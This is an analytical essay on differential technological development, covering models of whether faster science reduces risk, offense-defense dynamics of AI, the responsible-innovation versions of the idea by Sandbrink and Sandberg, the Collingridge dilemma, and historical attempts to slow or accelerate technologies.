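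AI could shrink the head start by giving small groups expertise that they would otherwise have to recruit. Let $x$ be the fraction of the gap between $A_t$ and $a_t$ that AI opens up to them. They now have $a_t+x(A_t-a_t)$ capabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the new ratio by $A_t$, and using the fact that $a_t/A_t=1/(1+g)^T$, gives

$$\frac{sA_t}{o\,[a_t+x(A_t-a_t)]}=\frac{s}{o\left[\dfrac{1-x}{(1+g)^T}+x\right]}.$$

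The paper appears to have a 1 in place of the final $x$. That must be a slip, because with the 1, setting $x=0$ would not give the first formula.

If science produces safe and offensive capabilities equally often ($s=o$) and small groups lag by 20 years, the ratio is as follows.

| Annual growth in capabilities | No help from AI ($x=0$) | AI opens half the gap ($x=0.5$) | AI opens all of it ($x=1$) |
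|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

Without AI, doubling the growth rate raises the defenders' advantage from about three capabilities for every two to more than two for every one. If AI opens half the gap, the same acceleration helps much less, and when $s=o$ the ratio can never exceed $1/x$, or 2 in this case, however fast science becomes. If AI opens the whole gap, faster science doesn't improve the ratio.

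The result depends heavily on $T$ staying the same as $g$ rises. Suppose that whatever doubles the growth rate from 2% to 4% also halves the lag from 20 years to ten. Without any further help from AI, the ratio is then $1.04^{10}$, or 1.48, which is almost unchanged. This is a serious worry because a technology that makes research easier for everyone could easily do both.

Clancy also leaves out hostile states. A government with a biological weapons programme is a large organisation, so it gets new capabilities as early as the defenders do, and they lose their head start. The model also counts capabilities without weighting them by importance, although one pathogen with no countermeasure could matter more than a hundred new sensors.

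Danger can also increase while the ratio improves. In the example without AI, small groups have about 79% more offensive capabilities after 50 years of 4% growth than after 50 years of 2% growth. Defenders have gained even more, but this makes people safer only if the additional defences work against the additional threats.

Clancy wrote a long defence of the idea that better science reduces risk, then moved it to an appendix because, to his surprise, it "probably does not matter quantitatively". As a starting point, he assumes that an extra year's worth of progress from better-run science would reduce the annual danger from engineered pandemics by the same proportion as a year of science reduces ordinary mortality, which he estimates at about 0.26%. But the same progress would also bring the danger forward by a year. To offset that, the annual risk of extinction would have to fall by about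 2% and stay lower, so by his rough figures the improvement is several times too small.

### Speeding up progress in general

If protective and dangerous technologies can't be told apart or developed separately, the only choice left is how fast to develop them all. John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought even military secrecy kept them apart for only perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years of separation could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

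Faster progress could reduce total risk even if it makes each year more dangerous. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which larger economies carry more risk, but richer societies also spend more on safety. The world passes through a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to invest heavily in protection. Faster growth makes this period more dangerous per year but also shorter. To take invented numbers, 40 years at a 0.5% annual risk of catastrophe carry a total risk of about 18%, while 20 years at 0.8% carry about 15%. If the annual risk rose to 1.2% instead, faster growth would increase the total risk. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, or whether safety spending would ever grow enough to offset the danger.

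Clancy tried to put real forecasts into a model of this kind, using a tournament in which subject experts debated existential risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. He estimates that, once dangerous biotechnology arrives, the superforecasters' answers imply a 0.00016% annual risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. The experts' answers imply 0.02286%, about 140 times as high.

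Clancy's model weighs this risk against the higher incomes and better health that science brings, so it tests more than whether science reduces risk. In the version with more realistic health effects, someone who accepts the experts' figure should prefer to pause science for a year if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 such years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years could favour a pause under either figure.

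Nick Beckstead made a simpler calculation for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, in a 2015 GiveWell Blog post, *Differential technological development*. The post presumes by default that economic and technological development is good. Its calculation covers only advanced AI and in effect weighs Bostrom's state risks against the step risk of building it.

Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, each year contributes about 0.16 points, and getting safe AI a year sooner avoids that much risk. But it also leaves a year less for safety research. If 20 more years of that research would halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds 0.125 points. On these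 assumptions, speeding up AI slightly reduces total risk.

Slightly different estimates would have reversed the answer. If the participants had put the AI risk at 7% and everything else at 12%, each year of speeding up would have avoided 0.14 points of other risk but given up 0.175 points of risk reduction from preparation. Brian Tomasik commented under the post that he put the AI risk at close to ten times all the others combined, which makes speeding up look much worse.

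Beckstead has little confidence in the survey's figures and lists many limitations. For example, the other risks probably aren't spread evenly over time. If AI is due in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI five years earlier wouldn't reduce the danger from nanotechnology, since AI would have arrived first anyway. He concludes that the net effect of faster AI is unclear, which seems right given how easily the answer changes. A presumption in favour of progress, though perhaps sensible for most purposes, isn't evidence that speeding up a particular technology reduces risk.

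### Applying the test to AI

AI systems raise the same difficulties as Nielsen's cases. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that whether an AI system favours offence or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, rather than being intrinsic to the technology. The same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

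Narrow systems, like general ones, can be used to help or to harm. Corsi and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a system with great depth in one field, and note that such depth could help people discover new treatments or design harmful biological agents. A narrow system may have fewer possible misuses than a general model, but that doesn't make it protective.

They propose six things to examine and work through the example of AI that can both produce and detect disinformation.

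| What to examine | What it covers | How it matters for disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | The breadth and depth of what the system can do | Medical knowledge helps a system write plausible false health advice, or spot subtle errors in it |
| Accessibility and control | Who can use the system and how finely they can direct it | Free access lets anyone produce false stories at scale |
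| Adaptability | How easily people can modify it | Propagandists can remove filters; defenders can update detectors |
| Release and spread | How the developer distributes it and where it can run | A developer can watch for misuse through its own service, but not on other people's computers |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and audits | Unusually heavy use can reveal a propaganda campaign |
| Social and political setting | Regulation and international tensions | A tense election gives foreign governments a motive; labelling rules help readers |

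The table makes it easier to see what to look for, but it doesn't show whether a technology reduces risk overall. Greater capability and adaptability help both propagandists and the people trying to catch them, and the framework has no method for adding up these effects. Corsi and colleagues recognise that it still needs measurable indicators. For now, the framework is most useful for drawing attention to access and safeguards. Tight access limits both offence and defence, while good safeguards can block many harmful uses and leave most defensive ones available.

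Corsi and colleagues also think offence is often easier, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. By contrast, Clancy argues that defenders have more resources and get new technology earlier. Both points can be true, and which matters more probably varies by field.

Suppose an AI tool can find 190 of a program's 200 security flaws. If the developer runs the tool first and fixes what it finds, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. If the attacker runs it first, they have 190 flaws to exploit. The tool is neutral in Bostrom's sense, but its effect on security depends almost entirely on who uses it first and how quickly the repairs reach users.

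The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity as unsettled for similar reasons. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working without human help found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But the same skill is useful to attackers, who can use whatever works. Defenders are more constrained, because operators of critical systems need to know that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there are no standard methods for checking.

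Governments that try to restrict dangerous cyber tools may therefore weaken their own defences, because attackers and defenders use many of the same methods. Some developers have responded by limiting certain products to vetted organisations. In Clancy's model, this lengthens the defenders' head start, though perhaps not by much. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) anyone can download. A defender who relies on exclusive access might have months to prepare, far less than the 20 years in the worked example.

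Some uses of AI come closer to Nielsen's clear cases. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate old software from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Attackers gain very little when other people's software has fewer flaws. The AI doing the translation may still be dual-use, since a system that can rewrite code securely can probably also find the weak points in it. A clearly protective application can therefore depend on a dual-use capability.

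Biology looks less favourable to defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. AI could help people detect outbreaks and develop drugs and vaccines faster, but they warn that well-intentioned defensive research may also accelerate offence. They raise a similar concern about AI that helps governments analyse large amounts of data, because it could improve public services or enable surveillance and social control.

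Some protections don't require a better understanding of pathogens, such as reducing the spread of disease indoors and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Cleaner indoor air is one of the clearest examples in biosecurity of a technology that reduces risk, because it would work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, and would be almost useless to someone planning an attack.

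## The responsible-innovation version of 2022

In an October 2022 preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues recast DTD as a principle of responsible innovation. They distinguished between making a dangerous thing safer by changing it, as a coded lock does for a nuclear weapon, and reducing its danger without changing it, as cleaner indoor air does for a pathogen. They wrote that people had discussed Bostrom's idea fairly widely, but within a limited community, and they wanted to bring it to other researchers and policymakers. As far as they knew, no earlier academic article had tried to set the principle out comprehensively.

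### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation was an obvious field to bring the idea to. Von Schomberg and Blok (2020) explain in *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis* that the concept is central to discussions of science and technology, especially in the European Union. It aims to steer research towards outcomes that society wants, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

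Researchers often divide responsible innovation into four practices. In *Reviewing responsible research and innovation*, Cuppen, van de Grift and Pesch take these from a 2013 framework by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten. Anticipation means thinking early about what a technology might do, including what could go wrong. Reflexivity means that researchers question their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means giving the public and other affected people a say, and responsiveness means changing course based on what everyone has learned.

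Self-spreading vaccines show what this would involve. They use a virus that passes from animal to animal and immunises each one. National Geographic's *The controversial quest to make a contagious vaccine* describes the only field trial so far. In 1999 the veterinarian José Manuel Sánchez-Vizcaíno and his team tested a vaccine on Isla del Aire, off eastern Spain, against two diseases that were decimating rabbits. Sandbrink warns in the article that nobody knows where an engineered, self-spreading organism will go after its release, and that some of its genetic material might get back into humans.

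A team that practised responsible innovation would ask early whether the virus could reach the mainland or infect other species. It would question its own belief that saving rabbits justifies the risk, consult farmers and neighbouring countries, and be ready to redesign or abandon the vaccine. But it could do all this without asking whether a safer way to immunise rabbits was nearly ready, or whether more money could help finish that method first.

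### From single technologies to portfolios

Sandbrink and colleagues think the whole field had this limitation, because most of its efforts had gone into shaping individual technologies. They want governments and other funders to consider a portfolio of technologies together and use some to reduce the risks from others. Sandberg describes this as treating the portfolio as a system with internal interactions.

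Other work suggests that they were mostly right about the field. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* describes a safety concept, in the spirit of responsible innovation, in which engineers anticipate a product's risks and try to prevent them. The concept is sensible, but it concerns the design of one product. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) cites a 2017 complaint that projects in the field had covered responsible research but not responsible innovation, because they paid too little attention to what happens after the research. People who seldom study what happens to one technology after the research are unlikely to compare several technologies.

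Anticipation is sometimes a legal duty. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* cites Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But a state can check every weapon it buys, one at a time, without considering which defences should exist first.

In *Broadening our horizons*, Bryce, Leach and colleagues (2020) had already urged the field to look beyond single products to "metatechnologies", the core information technologies that others build on. They argued that responsible innovation could not steer technology without taking account of how digital innovation was changing. But they were writing about technologies that depend on one another, whereas DTD concerns technologies that make one another safer.

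Sandbrink found a similar problem in the oversight of virology. His 2023 doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management*, argues that regulators examine dual-use research one project at a time, which works for the most dangerous projects but misses the risk from many less alarming ones. His remedy borrows from methods for cutting carbon emissions. Funders would give each project a dual-use score and use it to break ties between borderline proposals, which would encourage scientists to propose safer work.

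Responsible innovation differs from differential technology development (DTD) more in practice than in definition. A team that takes anticipation seriously is free to consider other technologies, but usually can't do much about them. Scientists working on a self-spreading vaccine can redesign it, while only their funder can move money to a rival method. DTD is therefore mainly advice for people who control many projects at once, and Sandbrink and colleagues address it to government funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies.

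DTD also has a gap, since it has no equivalent of inclusion. A research council could follow it without consulting anyone outside its offices. Sandberg thinks people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad but "often less on what makes things safer". This is probably true of seat belts, but it is less true of missile shields and brain-computer interfaces, where Nielsen found that people confidently contradict each other.

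### The principle and its four categories

The 2022 principle is that funders and others should "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". It is narrower than Bostrom's 2002 definition because it excludes a better washing machine, which makes no other technology less dangerous. It also seems to exclude asteroid deflection, which Bostrom's 2014 principle covers, because an asteroid is not a technology. But it is broader in that it gives no priority to existential risks.

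Sandbrink and colleagues sort the relevant technologies into four categories. The examples below come from Sandberg's chapter.

| Category | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe | Fossil fuel power plants, nuclear weapons |
| Safety | Reduces harm by modifying the risky technology | Carbon capture, weapon locks |
| Defensive | Reduces risk without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts, airbags |
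| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy, non-viral vaccine delivery |

These categories describe a technology's relation to a particular risk, so the same technology can belong to more than one, and anyone who uses them has to say which risk they mean. CFCs were a substitute with respect to poisoning, because they replaced toxic ammonia in refrigerators, but a risk-increasing technology with respect to the ozone layer.

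Carbon capture fits its category well when equipment on the power plant catches the carbon dioxide before it escapes. A machine that removes carbon dioxide from the open air doesn't change the plant, so it counts as defensive instead, even though the atmosphere may end up with the same amount of carbon dioxide either way.

Weapon locks are also clearly a safety technology, although they reduce only the risk that somebody fires the weapon without permission. A president with the codes can do as much damage as before. Sandberg also counts tools for verifying that others comply with an agreement as safety technologies, which is harder to justify. A satellite that photographs missile silos does not change the missiles, so by the definition it is a defensive technology.

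Seat belts fit their category worst. Sandberg calls seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags defensive, arguing that they add features without changing the car's basic technology. But a crumple zone is part of the car's body, so it is not just an added feature. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, lists seat belts, airbags, headlights and "crashworthy" glass among the innovations that resulted from manufacturers' duty to make safe vehicles. By the definitions in the table, these are all safety technologies.

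The word "basic" doesn't fix the problem with Sandberg's classification. His reasoning would also make a warhead's lock and a coal plant's carbon capture defensive, since the lock doesn't change how the warhead explodes and carbon capture doesn't change how the plant burns coal. A roadside crash barrier would have been a better example, because it protects people without altering any car.

Protective features in any category can move risk elsewhere as well as reduce it. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, notes that SUVs shift risk onto smaller cars and that flood barriers can increase erosion on neighbouring land. Counting only the effect on an SUV's passengers would overestimate how much safer it made the roads.

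Clean energy is the most straightforward substitute, because electricity from a solar panel does the same work as electricity from coal. But it reduces emissions only as much as it replaces coal. If a country adds 30 units of solar power while its demand for electricity also grows by 30 units, it burns as much coal as before. Its emissions don't fall, although they are lower than they would have been without the panels.

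Sandberg explains that people have proposed self-spreading vaccines as a cheap way to immunise wild animals that carry disease, and that non-viral delivery could do the same with less risk. But a vaccine that doesn't spread has to reach each animal separately, so much of the cost advantage is lost. Whether it offers "similar benefits" depends on how much more a government is willing to pay.

Another good substitute, according to Sandberg, is to keep the virus but make its genetic changes non-heritable. By the definitions, this is a safety technology, because it modifies the risky vaccine instead of replacing it. The LessWrong post *Beyond defensive technology* raises a similar case when it looks for substitutes for weapons and suggests landmines that deactivate or biodegrade after a time. These could be called modified landmines or replacements for landmines, and the choice of label makes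 no important difference.

The same post reports the view that a cyberattack can substitute for war, since it lets a state pursue its political aims less provocatively. This example is more worrying because a less provocative form of attack may also be more tempting. If states use it often enough, total harm could rise even though each attack does less damage than a war.

The boundary between safety and defensive technologies matters more, because it often determines who has to cooperate. A carmaker has to agree to fit crumple zones, and a government has to agree to put locks on its own weapons. But a city can build crash barriers, and a country can stockpile vaccines, without permission from whoever makes the dangerous thing.

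### Sandberg's examples from biotechnology

In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues single out synthetic biology and AI as fields where differential technology development may be particularly promising for reducing catastrophic risks. Sandberg's chapter, which draws partly on their paper, works through specific cases.

He starts with a clear example from another field. Powerful quantum computers will be able to crack nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to deploy resistant encryption before such computers exist. The new encryption is a defensive technology because it protects against quantum computers without changing them. It has to be in place well before they arrive, because someone can copy an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later.

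In biology, Sandberg discusses gain-of-function research, the disputed practice of deliberately giving pathogens dangerous new properties in order to study them. He proposes advancing universal vaccines, which would work against the whole class of pathogens under study, and building weak points into the modified pathogens. The vaccines are a defensive technology and the weak points are a safety technology. A vaccine would also help if somebody released a related pathogen on purpose, whereas a weak point helps only with pathogens from laboratories that agree to insert it.

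Customers can order synthetic DNA online, so an attacker could try to buy the genetic material for a pathogen. Many would-be attackers would be easier to stop at this stage than later. Sandberg wants research on screening that does more than compare orders with a blacklist of known pathogens. A blacklist cannot catch a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, will need further innovation, presumably because their users don't have to order from a company that can check the sequence.

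He describes xenobiology, the engineering of organisms with a different genetic code, as a safeguard in case genetically modified organisms escape into the environment. Wild species can't read this code, so the engineered organisms should be unable to pass their genes to them. DARPA's Safe Genes programme has pursued other methods, including ways to reverse or inhibit gene editing and to clean up after a release. But organisms made through xenobiology might have an advantage over natural ones, which researchers would also have to prevent.

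Sandberg acknowledges that most of these protections already exist in some form. He expects faster progress in biotechnology to create a more urgent need for them, and for better detection of biological hazards and faster vaccine development. In this part of the chapter he treats AI as a danger, warning that AI-supported genomics and automated laboratories may put dangerous biology within reach of many more people.

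### Making AI safe and using AI for protection

For AI itself, Sandberg considers it "very clear" that methods for making powerful AI safe should come before powerful AI, because disaster seems likely otherwise. He has in mind AI alignment, which he describes as designing a system that is intrinsically motivated to behave well, or at least does not pursue goals that conflict with human flourishing.

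Sandberg argues for alignment by ruling out the alternatives. Powerful AI is so desirable that he doubts people will give it up. Limits on behaviour, such as keeping industrial robots away from people, suit only some uses. A self-driving car has to share the road, and a system that answers open-ended questions can't work from a fixed list of replies. He also thinks shaping a smart system's motivations is far more feasible than confining an unruly one.

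Alignment is a safety technology because it modifies the AI, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The order may be clear, but which research belongs on which side is less so. Training a system to follow instructions more reliably can reduce accidents, but it can also make the system more profitable, which would attract money for building stronger ones. A system that obeys its user is also dangerous if the user is a terrorist. Sandberg's definition partly avoids this problem because it concerns good behaviour rather than obedience.

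Using AI to protect people from other dangers is a separate matter. Suppose a narrow system helps researchers design a vaccine two years sooner. The vaccine is the defensive technology, and the AI is a tool for getting it earlier. Using the AI this way makes neither it nor the pathogen safer. Sandbrink and colleagues' categories have no obvious place for such a tool, although many people who want protective AI applications hope for this kind of help.

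In other cases, AI is itself the protective technology. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA would be a safety technology for DNA synthesis, and one that spots scams written by AI would be a defensive technology against AI. These systems need some alignment, in the loose sense that they have to do their job, but they could be useful long before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Success at building them is therefore little evidence of success at alignment, and the reverse is also true, since a perfectly aligned chatbot might do nothing for biosecurity.

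Superintelligence would join the two. Sandberg reports Bostrom's argument for developing it before advanced nanotechnology but adds the word "safe", which makes alignment a precondition. On this version, AI development should be "cautious but speedy".

Sandberg calls the argument widely debated and adds that some risks might be too hard even for a superintelligence to handle, and that its existence might create new ones. He points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet our own inventions often surprise us. This comparison is a reason not to assume that enough intelligence makes every danger manageable, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail.

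*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), from the month before the preprint, applies DTD very differently. It describes a policy of delaying all risky technologies, including advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, while investing in AI safety and biosafety. Delaying only AI could leave people to face advanced nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help. Delaying all risky technologies together would avoid this, though the paper acknowledges that the necessary coordination may be hard.

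The paper argues that delaying AI by another year might be worthwhile even if the other technologies could not be slowed, because AI is probably the largest step risk. A delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not be worthwhile, because the other new technologies together carry far more risk than the state risks do.

A slowdown this broad would also delay protections such as vaccines made with synthetic biology. Sandberg instead gives examples of particular protections within biotechnology. He accepts that slowing risky technologies can be important but thinks speeding up protective ones deserves more investigation.

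### Three names in two years

In 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues considered calling their idea "responsible innovation sequencing" or "differential progress". They kept a name close to Bostrom's because they thought it would best bring the paper into the literature on responsible innovation. By December 2023 they had changed the subtitle from "a responsible innovation principle" to "an innovation governance consideration". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024 and gave the approach a new name.

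The abstracts changed along with the names.

| Subject | October 2022 | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | Has largely focused on individual technologies | DTD is one lens and no substitute for it | Appears only as a keyword |
| Risky technologies | May be worth delaying | May be worth delaying or halting | May be worth delaying or halting |
| Acting late | Can still help late in a harmful technology's spread | No claim | No claim |
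| AI and synthetic biology | Particularly promising against potential catastrophic risks | Particularly promising against potential risks | Can address risks |

The biggest retreat came in 2023, when DTD changed from a principle to follow into a consideration to weigh against others. The revised abstract presents it as a way to generate options that "can then undergo more holistic consideration". The revision dropped the criticism of responsible innovation, the word "catastrophic", and the claim that DTD can help late in a technology's spread. It also tied the approach to reducing "a specific risk", which is an improvement because the four categories make sense only in relation to a particular risk.

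The 2024 abstract makes stronger claims than the earlier versions in some respects. It no longer states that the approach is only one lens. *Risk-sensitive innovation* also claims that the approach can address risks from AI and synthetic biology, whereas the earlier versions called DTD promising for both. The abstract still mentions the possibility of halting a technology, which the 2022 abstract didn't. It gives no reason for the new name.

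The old name still appears in several places. "Differential technological development" is among the 2024 article's keywords, and the course Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics assigns the paper under its 2023 title, asking students to apply the idea to biosecurity risks from AI and biotechnology. Sandberg's chapter came out under the old name in September 2024, two months after the article. He had deposited the manuscript at Oxford by March, so his use of the old name doesn't show that he rejected the new one.

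"Risk-sensitive innovation" is also a less informative name. A company can be sensitive to risk by testing its products carefully without changing the order in which any two technologies arrive.

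## When the order of technologies can be changed

To change the order in which technologies arrive, people need to foresee what a technology will do and be able to speed it up or slow it down. *Risk-sensitive innovation* claims only that both are "sometimes viable". Unfortunately, people tend to be able to change a technology's pace when they can't foresee what it will do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

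David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of controlling a technology in 1980. While the technology is new, a government could change its course easily but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a technology gathers supporters as it spreads, and these supporters have reasons to resist later attempts to control it. For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when millions of people already owned cars and a large industry made them.

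*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate errors, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Many small power plants, for example, leave more room to change course than a few huge ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. A substitute technology also leaves room to change course. A country that has kept solar research going has an alternative if coal turns out to be worse than expected.

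The dilemma is also milder in some fields. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". If a new kind of factory burns coal, regulators know roughly what it will emit before anyone builds it.

Strong control can also make up for weak knowledge. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Research is similarly easy to control because it depends on funders. Biologists paused some early genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the danger, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened, although according to the article this could have been luck.

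The hard cases include harms that nobody has seen before, such as the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, and technologies whose effects depend mostly on how people respond to them.

### When people can foresee the effects

Inventors are not always the best people to predict the effects of their inventions. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Sandberg thinks useful foresight is easier in three situations.

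The first case is when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive than any existing weapon long before they could build one. Likewise, gain-of-function research on pathogens is dangerous because of the properties it is meant to create.

Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that Sandberg expects it to become nearly impossible to keep one's genome private. But a smooth trend can have abrupt effects. A scam that earns an average of two cents per message remains unprofitable when the cost of a message falls from ten cents to three, but becomes profitable when it falls to one.

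Finally, when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can observe its effects on early users, as happened with car safety. This works only if somebody is looking where the effects occur, which for CFCs was the stratosphere.

Sandberg's main example of failed foresight is Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who studied how surfaces scatter radar waves. In the 1960s, officials told him that his work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) describes how a US Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical literature brought his work to the designers of stealth aircraft. It filled gaps in the existing theory of radar scattering, and the designers, especially those at Northrop, which later built the B-2 bomber, recognised it as a breakthrough.

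The censors' mistake is easier to understand in light of how ambitious the American programme was. It aimed to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. This distance $R$ depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section $\sigma$, a measure of how large it looks to radar:

$$R\propto\sigma^{1/4}.$$

Cutting the distance at which radar could detect an aircraft tenfold required a radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Designers could model an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes, but solving the equations took enormous amounts of calculation. Stealthy shapes also tended to be unstable in the air, so the aircraft needed computers to make corrections faster than a pilot could. A censor would have had to foresee cheap computing and connect it to Ufimtsev's theory to see the danger in the theory.

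Even the Americans did not see all the strategic implications until the programme was under way, and Soviet military theorists saw some of them first. The case shows how badly a well-informed institution can misjudge basic research. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people don't tend to retell cases in which censors correctly judged a paper harmless.

### Slowing technologies down

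Bostrom argued that people evade bans on lucrative technologies. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that none of those he considers was completely effective, but that some worked much better than others. Bans tend to work when the technology requires large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one body can impose and enforce the ban. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions.

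| Attempt | Result | Sandberg's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons | Fairly successful | States could restrict materials and key components, and applied political pressure |
| Banning blinding laser weapons (agreed 1995) | Largely successful | Countries have shown little interest in them |
| US limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s | Failed | Code is easy to copy, and internet trade was growing |
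| Banning recreational drugs | Failed to stop widespread use | Demand is strong, and producers keep finding ways round the law |

The Red Cross praised the laser ban as the first since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle, but the ban may not be changing much, because few countries want to break it. Some armies have also developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get around it. Nuclear weapons are better evidence that restrictions can work, because several states have wanted them badly. Even there, Sandberg thinks political pressure has mattered more than law.

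The drug bans had the side effect of drastically reducing scientific research on the drugs, while criminals went on inventing new ones and better ways to make them. Scientists work in the open and need funding and permission, so a ban stops them first. This should worry advocates of DTD, because a ban on a dangerous area of biology might stop the people who would have developed the defence and leave a secret weapons programme untouched. An exemption for defensive research would help, but scientists who work with dangerous pathogens can often describe their work as defensive.

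### Speeding technologies up

Sandberg thinks speeding up a protective technology is often easier than slowing down a dangerous one, partly for political reasons. Researchers resist when a government threatens to cut their funding but welcome new money.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the famous examples of acceleration, and he thinks they brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade. They are poor models because both came out of national rivalries and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He expects money to go further in neglected fields, where the first studies often teach researchers the most, and he considers a technology's lack of glamour a good sign.

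Solar power is his more peaceful example. According to a pattern known as Swanson's law, the price of a solar module falls by 20% every time the total number ever shipped doubles. If $P_0$ is the starting price, the price after $d$ doublings is

$$P_d=P_0\times0.8^d.$$

After ten doublings, the price is therefore about 11% of the original. Under the law, the price depends on total shipments rather than years, so it falls sooner if people buy panels faster.

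| Doublings | Total shipped, relative to the start | Price, relative to the start | Years if the total doubles every 2 years | Years if it doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 41% | 8 | 20 |
| 7 | 128 times | 21% | 14 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11% | 20 | 50 |

Early solar panels could not compete with fossil fuels on price, so someone had to buy them for another reason or subsidize others to buy them. Germany, for instance, guaranteed producers of solar electricity a generous price from 2000. In the table, a subsidy that shortens the doubling time from five years to two would bring the cheapest panels forward by 30 years, even if the 20% figure stayed the same.

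It is hard to tell how much of the fall in price subsidies caused. More sales make panels cheaper because manufacturers learn and standardise, but cheaper panels also sell better. If an unrelated advance in materials had cut the price, sales would have risen and the curve might have looked much the same. Sandberg also mentions that survivorship bias may contribute to such curves, since technologies that never got cheaper tend to disappear from the record.

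He credits "persistent interest" in improving the technology, but concedes that recognising a technology's importance is rarely enough, and cites green technology as evidence. Foresight probably mattered mainly as a reason to spend the money, and it didn't have to be very accurate. Sandberg suggests that the early supporters of solar power may have worried mostly about running out of fossil fuels, which turned out to be a less important reason, and that pollution and climate change became strong motives later.

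Solar power also had an advantage that many protective technologies lack. Once panels were cheap enough, people bought them to save money, and those purchases paid for further doublings. A vaccine against a future pandemic, by contrast, may need public money indefinitely.

### When one actor is enough

There is a more general reason to expect speeding up to be easier. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a new organism into the environment, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

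$$1-(1-p)^n=1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx0.65.$$

On average nine of the ten laboratories decide against it, yet the release happens about two times in three.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that a harmful project can go ahead even if everybody means well. In their model, each actor estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the project happens. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

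They give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, thinking they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

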